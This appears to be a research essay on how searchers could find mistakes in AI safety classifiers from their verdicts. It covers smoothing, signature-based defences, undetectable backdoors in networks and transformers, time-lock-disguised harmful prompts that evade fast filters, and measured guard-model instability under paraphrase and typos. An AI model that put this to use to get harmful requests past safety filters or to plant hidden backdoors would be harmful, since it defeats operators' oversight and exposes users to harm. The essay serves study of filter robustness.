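Smoothing can greatly reduce the work needed to solve a difficult problem and still leave it difficult. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner who sees random inputs x in d dimensions, each with a label. The label is a known function g of how far x extends in one hidden direction, plus some random error, and the learner has to find that direction.

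The difficulty depends on g's *information exponent*, k. Any reasonable g is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials (a constant, then z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on), and k is the lowest degree above zero that appears in the sum. It is 1 for g(z) = z, 2 for z², and 3 for z³ − 3z. The definition also applies to yes-or-no functions, although Damian and colleagues' theorem assumes that g is differentiable. A half-space has k = 1, and the symmetrical "sandwich", where the slope cancels, has k = 2.

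When the dimension d is large, a random guess is almost at right angles to the hidden direction, with an overlap of typically about 1/√d on a scale from 0 to 1. The useful part of the gradient is proportional to this overlap raised to the power k − 1, so it is much weaker for larger k. For k of 3 or more, ordinary gradient descent that uses each example once needs about dᵏ⁻¹ examples. Damian and colleagues average the loss over random directions around the current guess, which reduces this to about d^(k/2), ignoring constants and logarithms.

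Averaging shrinks both the useful part of the gradient and its random error, but while the guess is poor, it shrinks the error more. With d = 10,000 and k = 3, smoothing raises the squared signal-to-noise ratio at the start from about 1 in 10¹² to 1 in 10⁸. Once the overlap reaches about 0.1, smoothing no longer helps. The algorithm turns it off when the guess is almost correct, so the procedure is a simple two-stage continuation. In simulations with k = 3, 4 and 5, the number of examples grew with d at close to the predicted rate.

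For d = 10,000, smoothing reduces the number of examples needed from about 10⁸ to 10⁶ when k = 3, and from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁰ when k = 5. When k = 20, it reduces the number from 10⁷⁶ to 10⁴⁰, which is still impossible in practice. Damian and colleagues also show that methods relying on correlations between labels and functions of the inputs can't do much better than d^(k/2) unless they make exponentially many queries. Methods that use the data in other ways can sometimes do better.

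A hard-label search would probably gain less from smoothing. Damian and colleagues' learner is given g, so it can calculate the average over many directions from a single example. A searcher who doesn't know the classifier's rule has to query the classifier separately for every noisy copy of an input.

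## Can secrecy or computational hardness block every search?

A parity classifier defeats averaging, but a searcher can get past it by flipping one bit at a time. To resist every search, a classifier needs protection that doesn't depend on the searcher's method. Cryptography may provide it, because cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can forge a digital signature. Secrecy may also help, because a searcher who doesn't know how the classifier was trained may need many queries to find its mistakes, even with unlimited computing power.

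### A signature on every input

A digital signature scheme uses two keys. The holder of the signing key can sign a message by attaching a short string, called a signature, and anyone with the verification key can check that the signature matches the message. Someone without the signing key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages.

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses signatures to protect a classifier that misclassifies points close to many of its inputs. Each input in the task contains data x, a signature of x and the verification key. A new classifier checks the signature first. If the signature is valid, the original classifier labels x. Otherwise, the new classifier rejects the input as tampered with, which for a safety classifier would mean blocking it.

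Suppose an attacker starts with a signed input x that the classifier labels correctly. Finding another valid signature for x doesn't change the label. Changing x to a nearby input x′ that the classifier mislabels makes the signature invalid, so the attacker has to forge a new one. The attacker could also replace the verification key with one whose signing key they hold. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, which spreads it over enough bits that the classifier can recover it after a limited number of changes.

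For example, suppose x has 10,000 bits and changing 20 of them fools the old classifier. The signature has 256 bits, and the coded key can still be decoded after any 1,000 changes. With unlimited computing power, an attacker can change the 20 bits and try signatures until one fits, so there is a mistake within 276 changes. But there are about 10⁷⁷ signatures to try. An efficient attacker can't find this mistake, or any other within 1,000 changes, without breaking the signature scheme.

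Smoothing fails here because noise that flips 5 per cent of the bits leaves x intact only about once in 10²²³ copies, and the classifier rejects almost all the others. The theorem also rules out every other efficient method. Reading the classifier's code doesn't help, because checking a signature requires no secret. This result doesn't contradict the search that works for every set under a product distribution, because a signature depends on the message, so the coordinates are not independent.

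### Who signs the prompts?

Garg and colleagues generate new keys for every input so that anyone can produce examples of the task and a learner needs no special information. This also lets anyone sign inputs, so a searcher can create a pair of keys, sign every query with them, and search the old classifier as if there were no signature check. When the searcher finds a mistake x′ close to x, they can sign that too. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the new verification key differs from the original in more bits than the attacker may change. But those bits have no meaning for the person or model that reads the input, so the limit gives little protection when users can write the whole input.

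An operator could build one verification key into the classifier and keep the signing key secret. The classifier would pass only inputs that the operator has signed. Every harmful input that the old classifier wrongly allows would still have a valid signature, but no outsider could compute it. As long as the operator never signed such an input, these inputs and their signatures would form a large target set that no efficient search could reach. This refutes the claim that every classifier is searchable, whatever method the searcher uses.

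It would be a poor safeguard for a chatbot, however, because ordinary prompts arrive unsigned. If the operator signed every prompt automatically, the attacker's prompts would be signed too. If the operator signed only prompts that seemed safe, the system judging them would be the real safety classifier, and the attacker could search for its mistakes.

Garg and colleagues also construct a task for classifiers that must always give a label. Each input has n slots for signatures, and the classifier labels it 1 if any slot contains a valid one. Before an attack, all of an input's slots hold the same string, which is a valid signature if the correct label is 1 and invalid if it is 0. An attacker with unlimited computing power can turn any 0 into a 1 by putting a valid signature in one slot, so half of all inputs are vulnerable. An efficient attacker can't forge a signature, and turning a 1 into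 a 0 would take too many changes. This task is even more artificial, since the label depends only on whether the input is signed. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect a natural task such as recognising images.

### Hard to find means hard to solve

They also prove that, conversely, if mistakes exist but efficient attackers can't find them, some problems in NP must be hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Suppose there are mistakes near 60 per cent of inputs, but efficient attackers can find them near only 10 per cent. For each input x with correct label y, they construct a logical formula that x′ satisfies exactly when it is close enough to x and the classifier doesn't label it y, so solving the formula means finding a mistake near x.

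About 60 per cent of these formulas have solutions, but efficient algorithms can solve only 10 per cent. To widen the gap, the proof combines many formulas into one larger problem, which requires solving at least 35 per cent of them. Nearly all of these larger problems have solutions, but after a further round of combination, efficient algorithms almost never find one. The argument requires an efficient way to generate inputs, and it shows that NP problems are hard on average rather than only in rare cases. The paper leaves open whether such a gap also implies the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and on which signatures depend.

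Each formula contains a full description of the classifier, so the converse applies to attackers who have that description. A searcher who sees only verdicts can fail even if no computational problem is hard, because the verdicts provide too little information. This happens when searching for one accepted string among 2¹⁰⁰.

### Keeping the training data secret

Głuch and Urbanke also prove a general lower bound on the number of queries their searcher needs. The searcher knows everything except the training examples and uses queries to choose a plan that moves each input by at most a distance r. The plan succeeds if it does at least half the greatest possible damage.

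Suppose no single plan succeeds on more than a share P of the classifiers that training might produce. With q yes-or-no queries, the searcher can receive at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so can choose among at most 2^q plans. Together these plans succeed on at most a share 2^q × P of the classifiers. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the searcher therefore needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − δ)/P).

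The bound is high when the classifier's boundary varies so unpredictably with the training data that no fixed plan works often. Głuch and Urbanke describe such boundaries as having high entropy. The bound grows only logarithmically as P shrinks, so a high bound requires an extremely unpredictable boundary. If P is one in a million and δ is 0.01, the bound guarantees only that a search needs at least 20 queries. For the bound to guarantee 1,000, P would have to be about 1 in 10³⁰¹.

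The nearest-neighbour classifier on two parallel lines is that unpredictable. A fixed plan would work only if it guessed correctly by chance in many separate places, so P shrinks exponentially with the number of training examples, m, and the bound grows in proportion to m. (The theorem covers searchers who must do a certain fraction of the greatest possible damage, and that fraction may be more than half.) If the learner instead separates the same lines with a straight boundary, two binary searches can locate it, however large m is.

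But a searcher may need only one mistake. Suppose the lines are one unit apart and each has an average of one training example per unit of length. For about one input in ten, the nearest example is on the wrong line, so the classifier gets that input wrong. A searcher who knows the correct labels, as Głuch and Urbanke's does, would find an error in about ten random queries. The order-m bound applies to turning a large share of all inputs into errors, which someone with a single harmful request does not need to do.

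Głuch and Urbanke also study quadratic networks, which have one hidden layer that squares its values. The task is to distinguish points on two spheres in d dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. In an earlier experiment that they cite, such a network with d = 500 had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet moving points by about 0.18 could make it misclassify half of them. The task looks the same from every direction, so the searcher can't know in advance where the errors lie. In a simplified model, where the errors form a single cap in a random position on one of the spheres, finding them takes on the order of d queries. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that real quadratic networks are at least as hard to attack. The network's boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe, so they expect about d² queries to be enough, or 250,000 for d = 500.

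Another theorem in the paper gives a lower bound on the number of queries a search needs. The bound rises with accuracy, though slowly, provided that no input near the data is much more likely than average to be an error. For an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ with half of all inputs vulnerable, the guaranteed minimum is at most about 64 queries.

They also describe a universal defence, which can be added to any classifier. It uses randomized smoothing and a random division of the input space to make the boundary less predictable, and at most doubles the error rate. If the two classes are a distance s apart, a searcher who can move inputs by r needs at least on the order of

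s/(r√d)

queries. With d = 10,000 and s = 1, and ignoring constants, the defence can force 100 queries only if the searcher's changes are no larger than 0.0001. At one query a minute, 100 queries take less than two hours.

### Auditing a classifier through its verdicts

An outside auditor who can see only verdicts faces a similar problem. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) study how many queries an auditor needs to estimate how often a classifier either misclassifies an input or changes its verdict on a nearby one.

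For classifiers with a straight boundary in the plane, whether an auditor can check the region around each input with a fixed number of queries depends on the region's shape. If it is a diamond, the auditor can query the input and the four corners, because any line that cuts through the diamond separates at least one corner from the centre. If it is a disc, no fixed number of queries is enough, because the line might cut off a thin sliver between the queried points.

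Allowing a small tolerance solves the problem for the disc. Suppose the auditor must detect any change of verdict within a distance of 1 but may also count changes up to 1.01 away. A regular polygon with 23 corners fits between the circles of radius 1 and 1.01, so querying its corners and the input is enough. The number of corners needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

Tolerance doesn't help if each possible classifier singles out just one point in the plane. The auditor can never rule out that the special point is one not yet queried, which is the same difficulty that a needle causes for a searcher. This difficulty arises even though the family of classifiers is about as simple as possible by VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity.

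Ashtiani and colleagues also prove a connection between searching and learning. Suppose some method can find a mistake near every vulnerable input, using a fixed number of queries for each. Then, under certain technical conditions, learning a robust classifier doesn't require many more examples than learning an ordinary one. So if robust learning does require far more examples under those conditions, no such method exists. This gives defenders only limited reassurance, because it rules out only methods that never miss a vulnerable input and never query outside the permitted distance. A real searcher can succeed while missing most mistakes, and can query distant inputs, as the search for product distributions has to.

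### Backdoors that nobody can find

Signatures can also hide mistakes that someone deliberately puts into a network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest trainer who adds a signature check to a finished classifier. The modified classifier treats part of each input as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, which it almost never is, the modified classifier returns the verdict the trainer chose. Otherwise, it returns the original classifier's verdict.

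The trainer can use the signing key to get any verdict by slightly changing any input. No efficient procedure without the key can find an input on which the original and modified classifiers differ, even given a full description of the modified one. Seeing examples of the trainer's altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. A neural network can perform the signature check in as few as four layers. Further training may not remove the check, because the trainer can build the network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

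For every harmful input, a safety classifier could therefore wrongly allow some nearby input, and no search without the key would find any of those allowed inputs. But the modified classifier also keeps all the original's mistakes, which may be easy to find. The backdoor proves only that a network can contain an unsearchable region, not that a whole classifier can be unsearchable.

For some simple networks, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can hide the existence of the backdoor even from someone who reads all the weights and training data. The trainer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. Under a standard assumption about lattice problems, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network. This backdoor is less secure once someone has used it. The trainer triggers it by adding the same pattern to every input,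 so anyone who compares one altered input with its original can find the pattern.

An operator can average the classifier's output over noise to disable some backdoors without finding them. This works if the noise is much larger than the changes that trigger the backdoor. But a trainer who expects the averaging can design a backdoor that uses larger changes and tolerates noise.

In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic functions to build a backdoor into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models. They designed it to be "unelicitable", so that even someone with full access to the weights can't find an input that triggers it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that Draguns and colleagues wrote the backdoor directly into the weights, and proves that an attacker couldn't achieve comparable secrecy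 just by labelling training examples. Training can't install a hidden rule that no efficient procedure can learn, and if a training procedure can teach a network the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many such examples can learn it by running the same procedure.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with two kinds of secret rule about lists of 16 numbers. One kind depended on a single number in a secret position. The attacker's models learned to apply it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and a defender with the same number of examples reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent. The other kind depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sides did no better than guessing, at about 50 per cent.

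This makes it unlikely that ordinary training on labelled examples would install a cryptographic rule by accident. But a rule that is easy to learn from examples can still be hard to discover without them. A long password, for instance, can be learned from a single example but is practically impossible to guess. Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, so the theorem gives a searcher no way to find the first one.

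### Harmful prompts that no fast filter can detect

Cryptography can also work against the classifier. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One kind requires squaring a number many times in a row and keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. For example, with n = 7 × 11 = 77, squaring 2 ten times leaves a remainder of 16. Someone who knows the primes can divide 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, get a remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16 directly. Without the primes, the only known approach is to do the squarings one after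 another, and extra computers don't speed it up.

In the construction, the sender encrypts a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle and disguises the result as an innocent prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't. A filter that allows nearly all innocent prompts must therefore allow nearly all of the disguised ones. When the sender and the model share a secret key, the result extends to any polynomial-time filter, even one that runs longer than the model. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check the model's output, in a setting where the filter can't feasibly judge whether an output is harmful.

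Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the language model in the proof is contrived, because it is built to look for hidden puzzles and follow what it finds. An ordinary model would treat the same prompt as innocent text. The main theorem also assumes that the filter is weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic because an operator with an equally capable and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model.

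The theorem limits what a classifier can detect, but it doesn't show how to find the classifier's mistakes from its verdicts. A sender who knows how the model decodes prompts doesn't have to search, because they can write a harmful prompt that will almost certainly pass on the first attempt. The verdicts don't help a searcher who lacks this knowledge, because the classifier allows the disguised prompts about as often as innocent ones.

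## Do trained classifiers behave like the easy cases or the hard ones?

A smoothed search has the steepest slope to follow when the classifier's boundary is flat, and almost none when the classifier is a hash-like set or a long parity. Mathematicians constructed those hard cases deliberately. Training produces classifiers differently, and only measurement can show whether they resemble the easy cases or the hard ones. Most measurements so far come from image classifiers.

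### A label averaged over noise

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested whether averaging could replace a missing score. They used Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories with 78 per cent accuracy. For each test photograph, they picked a wrong category at random and searched for a version that the network would put in that category, with no brightness value changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

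| What the network returned | Photographs tested | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all categories | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top category and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top category only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

In the last row, the search replaced the score with the share of slightly noisy copies that received the chosen label. The noise was uniform rather than Gaussian. Hiding the score made the search about 54 times as long, and nearly all of the increase came from averaging over 50 copies to get each replacement score. At one query a minute, 2.7 million queries take about five years.

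An input to this network has 268,203 numbers. By the earlier arithmetic for a flat boundary, one usable gradient would take about 700,000 queries, and the median search made only enough queries for four. It succeeded by taking many steps on much rougher estimates. Rough estimates add up to progress only if the slope points in a similar direction from one step to the next, which suggests that the boundary curves gently.

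The changes to the pictures were small enough that a person would still see the original object, so the new labels were mistakes. But the experiment tested smoothing without continuation, since the noise scale never changed. Each search also began from a picture that already had the chosen label, so it never had to find a distant accepted region.

Hard-label testing of image classifiers now needs far fewer queries than it once did. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a field in which researchers compete to make attacks work on small query budgets, and some leading methods no longer estimate a gradient.

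### How flat is the boundary?

If the boundary is flat, the share of noisy copies that cross it determines how far away it is. When 1 per cent of copies cross, the distance is 2.33σ. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested this prediction on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise scale at which the network misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies. They then used the network's gradients to look for the nearest misclassified point.

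For most images, the search found a mistake at close to the distance predicted from the noise. In one ImageNet example, the predicted distance to a particular kind of mistake was 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. In a CIFAR-10 example, the prediction was 0.081 and the search found a mistake at 0.159. These gaps are small compared with the distance between an image and its noisy copies. At σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away from the original, yet the prediction based on mistakes at that distance puts one about 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer.

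This favours a smoothed search, but the search still needs many queries. If the boundary is flat and 1 per cent of copies cross it, one usable gradient takes about 14n queries, which is 43,000 for a CIFAR-10 image and 3.8 million for an input to Inception v3.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) tested flatness in another way in *Robustness of classifiers*. A random direction in a space of n dimensions runs almost parallel to a flat boundary, so the distance to the boundary along it is about √n times the shortest distance. Along the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to √(n/m). They prove that these factors remain roughly correct for boundaries that curve only slightly.

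Experiments measured the distance to the decision boundary in four image networks, using 1,000 images for each. When the subspace had a hundredth of the full number of dimensions, the theory predicted that the boundary would be 10 times as far away as in the full space, and the measured averages were between 10.4 and 11 times. Two-dimensional cross-sections also showed nearly straight boundaries, except where the boundaries of several categories met.

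These results don't rule out a classifier whose mistakes are scattered in tiny pieces. Ford and colleagues came closer to ruling it out with a second test, which measured the distance to the nearest mistake from noisy copies of the image instead of from the clean image. For any classifier, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits the median distance to at most −σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of noisy copies that are mistakes. Only a flat boundary reaches this limit. If the mistakes were scattered like the members of a hash-like set, almost every noisy copy would have a mistake right beside it, and the distance would be far below the limit. In all five networks, the measured distances were close to the limit.

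This evidence is incomplete because it includes only mistakes found with noise or gradient search. Both methods would probably miss a single misclassified image surrounded by correctly classified ones. The measurements therefore show that the mistakes found with noise belong to broad regions, but not how many isolated mistakes also exist.

### Where the flat picture fails

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause mistakes, produced the largest departure from the prediction on CIFAR-10. The nearest mistakes were farther from the image than the errors under noise suggested. Fewer noisy copies would cross a flat boundary at that distance, so the region of mistakes must curve around the image or lie on several sides of it. Contributions to the slope from different sides partly cancel, as in the "sandwich", so a searcher would find a weaker slope than the pass rate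 suggests.

An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits did not fit the flat-boundary picture at all. It resisted small changes to every pixel, apparently by learning to round each pixel to black or white. But under noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was about 78 per cent, compared with about 97 per cent for an ordinary network. When the noise instead altered a fifth of the pixels completely, its accuracy was 27.5 per cent, compared with 81.4 per cent for the ordinary network. Adding noise would produce many mistakes in this network, but their frequency would be a poor guide to how close the nearest one is.

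Stability under one kind of noise also doesn't guarantee stability under another. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images, and it classified 57 per cent of very noisy photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 10 per cent when the same photographs were saved as compressed JPEGs, which look almost identical. Noise training and adversarial training both made networks worse at recognising images with fog or very low contrast.

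It also matters where the mistakes are. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built an artificial image problem in which they knew the correct answer for every possible image, and they could find adversarial mistakes almost anywhere. When they allowed only images that the problem could produce, 90 per cent of those mistakes disappeared, and most of the rest were near the true boundary, where people also find the images difficult. Gaussian noise produces images that don't belong to the problem. Much of a smoothed search's success on photographs may therefore come from inputs that no camera would record, and a searcher who needs a natural-looking input would have fewer mistakes to find.

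### A missing slope and a missing mistake

Defenders have sometimes thought they had removed a classifier's errors when they had only removed the gradient used to find them. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined published defences for image classifiers in a paper on what they called obfuscated gradients. Ford and colleagues recount that some of these defences made gradients vanish, so standard searches stopped finding mistakes that were still there.

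Ford and colleagues then tested several of the failed defences on images with added Gaussian noise. The defences compressed the image, reduced the number of brightness levels, removed noise or resized the image at random. None made the network more accurate on the noisy images. Counting the network's mistakes on noisy copies of an image doesn't require a gradient, so a defence can't lower the count just by hiding the gradient. Ford and colleagues recommend the count as a quick check on any new defence.

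A hard label hides the classifier's slope in the same way, without changing which inputs the classifier accepts. If small changes to an input don't change the verdict, the operator therefore learns nothing about how many mistakes the classifier makes on inputs farther away.

A high error rate under noise proves that mistakes exist, but a low one doesn't rule out a backdoor or a single accepted string among 2¹⁰⁰. Passing this check is therefore weak evidence of safety against a searcher who has other methods.

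### Why training might avoid the hard cases

The measurements describe particular networks. A separate body of work asks whether training favours smooth functions in general.

*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) analyses functions as sums of waves and finds that networks built from ReLU units, a common, simple component, tend to learn functions dominated by low frequencies. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) explains that when such a network learns a sum of slow and fast waves, it fits the slow ones first, whatever their heights. This bias applies to the classifier's score but not to its verdict, because the threshold turns the score into a sharp jump, which contains every frequency. But a score that changes slowly can't cross the threshold repeatedly over a short distance, so the accepted region is unlikely to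 break into tiny pieces.

According to the same paper, however, natural data may lie on a folded surface within the input space, and a function that changes slowly across the space can change quickly along that surface. A classifier can therefore look smooth under random noise but still be erratic on the inputs people send.

For strings of bits, researchers usually measure sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that would alter the output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes it as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. The parity of a 10,000-bit string has a sensitivity of 10,000 for every string. A majority vote over the same bits has an average sensitivity of about 80, because a single change matters only when the vote is nearly tied.

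Transformers, the networks behind many safety classifiers, have trouble with highly sensitive functions. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to the network's weights. Suppose a transformer computes a yes-or-no function with outputs of +1 and −1, and someone makes a tiny random change to all its weights. On long enough inputs, the average squared change in the output is at least

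(average sensitivity)/n,

minus a term that becomes small when the network is wide. For parity this is close to 1, so even a tiny error in the weights ruins the answer. For majority it is close to 0. A transformer that computes parity therefore occupies an isolated point among the possible settings, and training is unlikely to land on it.

Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with 10 runs for each function and length. The networks that learned parity were more fragile on longer strings. For majority, copying the first bit and averaging the bits, fragility was orders of magnitude lower and hardly grew with length.

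Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to safety classifiers, which also have to generalise from limited examples. Hahn and Rofin assigned random labels to all 1,024 strings of 10 bits, trained a transformer on between 128 and 512 of them, and had it label the rest. The completed function was less sensitive than the original, and its sensitivity was lower when the transformer had seen fewer examples. If safety classifiers also generalise smoothly where they have few examples, their mistakes there should come in groups rather than as isolated points.

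The bias seems to exist before training starts. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove that for almost every setting of the weights, a transformer has many strings on which no single-bit change alters the output, once the strings are long enough. "Many" means at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5),

where N is the length of the string, D the width of the network and L its number of layers. With D = 512, L = 6 and N = 10,000, this is about 10¹⁵⁰ strings. But there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ strings of that length, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a typical string is stable, even if 10,000 is long enough for it to apply. The experiments show a stronger effect. In randomly initialised transformers, sensitivities clustered heavily near zero, and the bias persisted after training.

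LSTMs, an older kind of language network, show the same tendency as transformers. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) compared random functions of 7 bits with functions computed by LSTMs with random weights. On a related measure that allows several bits to change together, the random functions scored about 4.5 and the LSTMs consistently scored lower.

Flipping one bit at a time quickly changes the label of a parity function, but it fails at an input where no single flip changes the label. Heavier noise can still reveal a slope there because it changes many bits at once. Transformers most easily learn functions with low sensitivity, where few single flips change the label, so a smoothed search suits these functions better than flipping one bit at a time.

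Hahn and Rofin's theorem is limited to very long inputs and transformers that read the whole input in both directions. It describes how good parameter settings are arranged rather than how training proceeds. It also doesn't apply when a network works in steps. A transformer that wrote down a running parity after each bit showed little fragility even on inputs about 300 bits long, because each step depended on only a few earlier values. A safety classifier that reasons in writing before giving its verdict could therefore compute more sensitive functions than one that answers immediately.

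A classifier biased towards simple functions can still learn the wrong one. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers trained on noisy inputs with correct labels. For many functions, the best predictor on noisy inputs is less sensitive to input changes than the true function, and transformers tend to learn that simpler predictor. A safety classifier trained on noisy inputs may therefore miss distinctions that the policy requires. Its mistakes would lie where the correct verdict changes abruptly, and they could cover regions broad enough for averaging to detect.

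### What happens to guard models?

The most important measurement here is the share of verdicts that change under random noise of increasing strength. Few direct tests of safety classifiers, often called guard models, include it, but recent studies measure related quantities.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It tests safety classifiers that read embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents text. Adding a controlled drift to these numbers, to imitate an update of the language model, made the classifiers fail sharply once the drift reached about 1 to 2 per cent. At the largest drift, only 36 per cent of their high-confidence verdicts were correct. These classifiers are therefore unstable under small changes to their embeddings, but a user can change only the text and so can't move an embedding freely in every direction. The result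 also doesn't show whether the boundary is flat or fragmented, because small changes to many numbers can move an input across either kind.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models on paraphrased responses, counting a response as unstable if at least one paraphrase reversed its label. Fewer than 1 per cent of the responses that a model had confidently rated safe were unstable, compared with between 36 and 75 per cent of those it had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the model.

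The paraphrases were deliberate rewordings by a language model, so random noise may not have the same effect. If it did, blocked regions would be narrow and surrounded by allowed inputs, and a searcher could easily get noisy copies accepted. A response with many paraphrases also has many chances to flip, and the same language model judged whether the meaning had survived. Several of the percentages are exactly 50, 60 or 75, which suggests that some groups of confidently unsafe responses were small. After Pinneri and Louizos trained the models to score paraphrases alike, average flip rates fell by 45 to 81 per cent, and accuracy on a separate test improved for five of the six models.

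Newer guards for AI agents look steadier. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) measured how often translating or paraphrasing a request changed a guard's verdict, beyond the changes produced by a placebo. Where an agent's notes repeated the original request, translation added 1.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4.1 for TS-Guard, a specialised model. Where they didn't, it added 0.3 and 2.4. These figures count individual verdicts, so they can't be compared directly with the share of responses that have at least one unstable paraphrase. They also depend on a feature that images lack, because some guards reacted to a mismatch between the translated request and the agent's English notes.

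One study, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), does use random noise on text, though for sorting requests by intent rather than by safety. It added random typos to the inputs of Jev, the model discussed earlier as a safety filter, and Laya, a fine-tuned model. On clean text, Laya led by 1.2 points in English and 2.3 in Portuguese. With random typos, the results ranged from a 0.5-point lead for Laya to a 2.7-point lead for Jev. Separately, a few deliberately chosen typos reversed confident decisions by Laya. A small chosen change can therefore matter where random noise of the same size might not. A flat boundary in many dimensions would produce this pattern, but so would many other boundaries, so the resemblance to images is only suggestive.

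### How far the image results carry

The image results and the work on simplicity bias make it unlikely that ordinary training produces a classifier whose only mistakes are isolated and random. They suggest that a trained safety classifier has a slope to follow in some places. Query counts from images, such as 2.7 million, can't be assumed to hold for a guard model, because the count depends on the number of dimensions, the kind of noise and the starting point.

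These results are even weaker evidence about where a search would end. Ford and colleagues assume that adding noise to a picture leaves its correct label unchanged, so every changed verdict is a mistake. That is reasonable for a slightly grainy photograph, but a harmful request altered at random may no longer be a request for anything. A high pass rate among random variations of a blocked input could therefore mean that the target set is close, or only that noise easily destroys harmful content.

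An operator could separate the two by repeating Ford and colleagues' comparison on a guard model. The operator would measure how often noisy copies of blocked inputs pass at several noise scales, have people judge which accepted copies are still harmful, and use the model's gradients to search for the nearest wrongly allowed input. If the share of copies that were both accepted and harmful predicted the distance to that input, the flat picture would hold for the target set as well as for the accepted region.

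## What changes when the input is text rather than an image?

To repeat Ford and colleagues' comparison on a guard model, an operator would first have to decide what counts as a noisy copy of a text. Adding 0.01 to one of an image's brightness values gives another image. A text is a list of tokens (words or pieces of words), and no word is 0.01 away from "bread". Computers store tokens as numbers, but these are only labels, so token 5,001 need not resemble token 5,000.

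*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), a paper on detecting malicious software, describes a further problem. Gaussian noise doesn't change an input's length, and straight-line distance compares two inputs position by position. Deleting the first word of a text moves every later word up one place, so the two versions may differ in every position even though they are almost the same.

An operator can add noise to a text's embedding, as *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) does, but an outside searcher can't. In some classifiers, the last step is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, so the boundary in embedding space is exactly flat.

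Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, use the flat boundary to check toxic-language classifiers. They draw boxes around the internal representations of 10,000 toxic texts and calculate the lowest harm score in each box, which always occurs at a corner. For all three classifiers they trained, the boxes contained points that the classifier would allow. They could not turn those points back into text, so it is unclear whether any text maps to them. They say that defining a small, meaningful neighbourhood among texts themselves is still an open problem.

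### Noise made of edits

Research on text classifiers therefore uses random edits as noise. Deletion removes some tokens, masking replaces them with a blank marker, and substitution replaces them with other tokens. For deletion, let s be the probability that each token survives, independently of the others. The smoothed verdict is

f_s(x) = E[f(z)],

where z is the random text left over from x. This is still the share of noisy copies that pass. A text of 20 tokens has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of surviving tokens, so in practice people estimate the average from a sample.

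The survival probability s replaces the noise scale. Continuation would start near s = 0, where almost every copy is empty and all inputs have nearly the same pass rate. It would then raise s to 1, where the average verdict over the copies equals the verdict on the original input.

Text can't change continuously, so there is no gradient in the ordinary sense. A searcher can only compare the averages of texts that differ by an edit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 20 tokens has about a million neighbours that differ in one token. Deletion noise never introduces a new token, so it gives no information about which replacement would help. Substitution noise gives this information, but slowly, because if it replaces a tenth of the tokens at random, a particular token appears in a particular place about once in 500,000 copies.

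### What an average over edits guarantees

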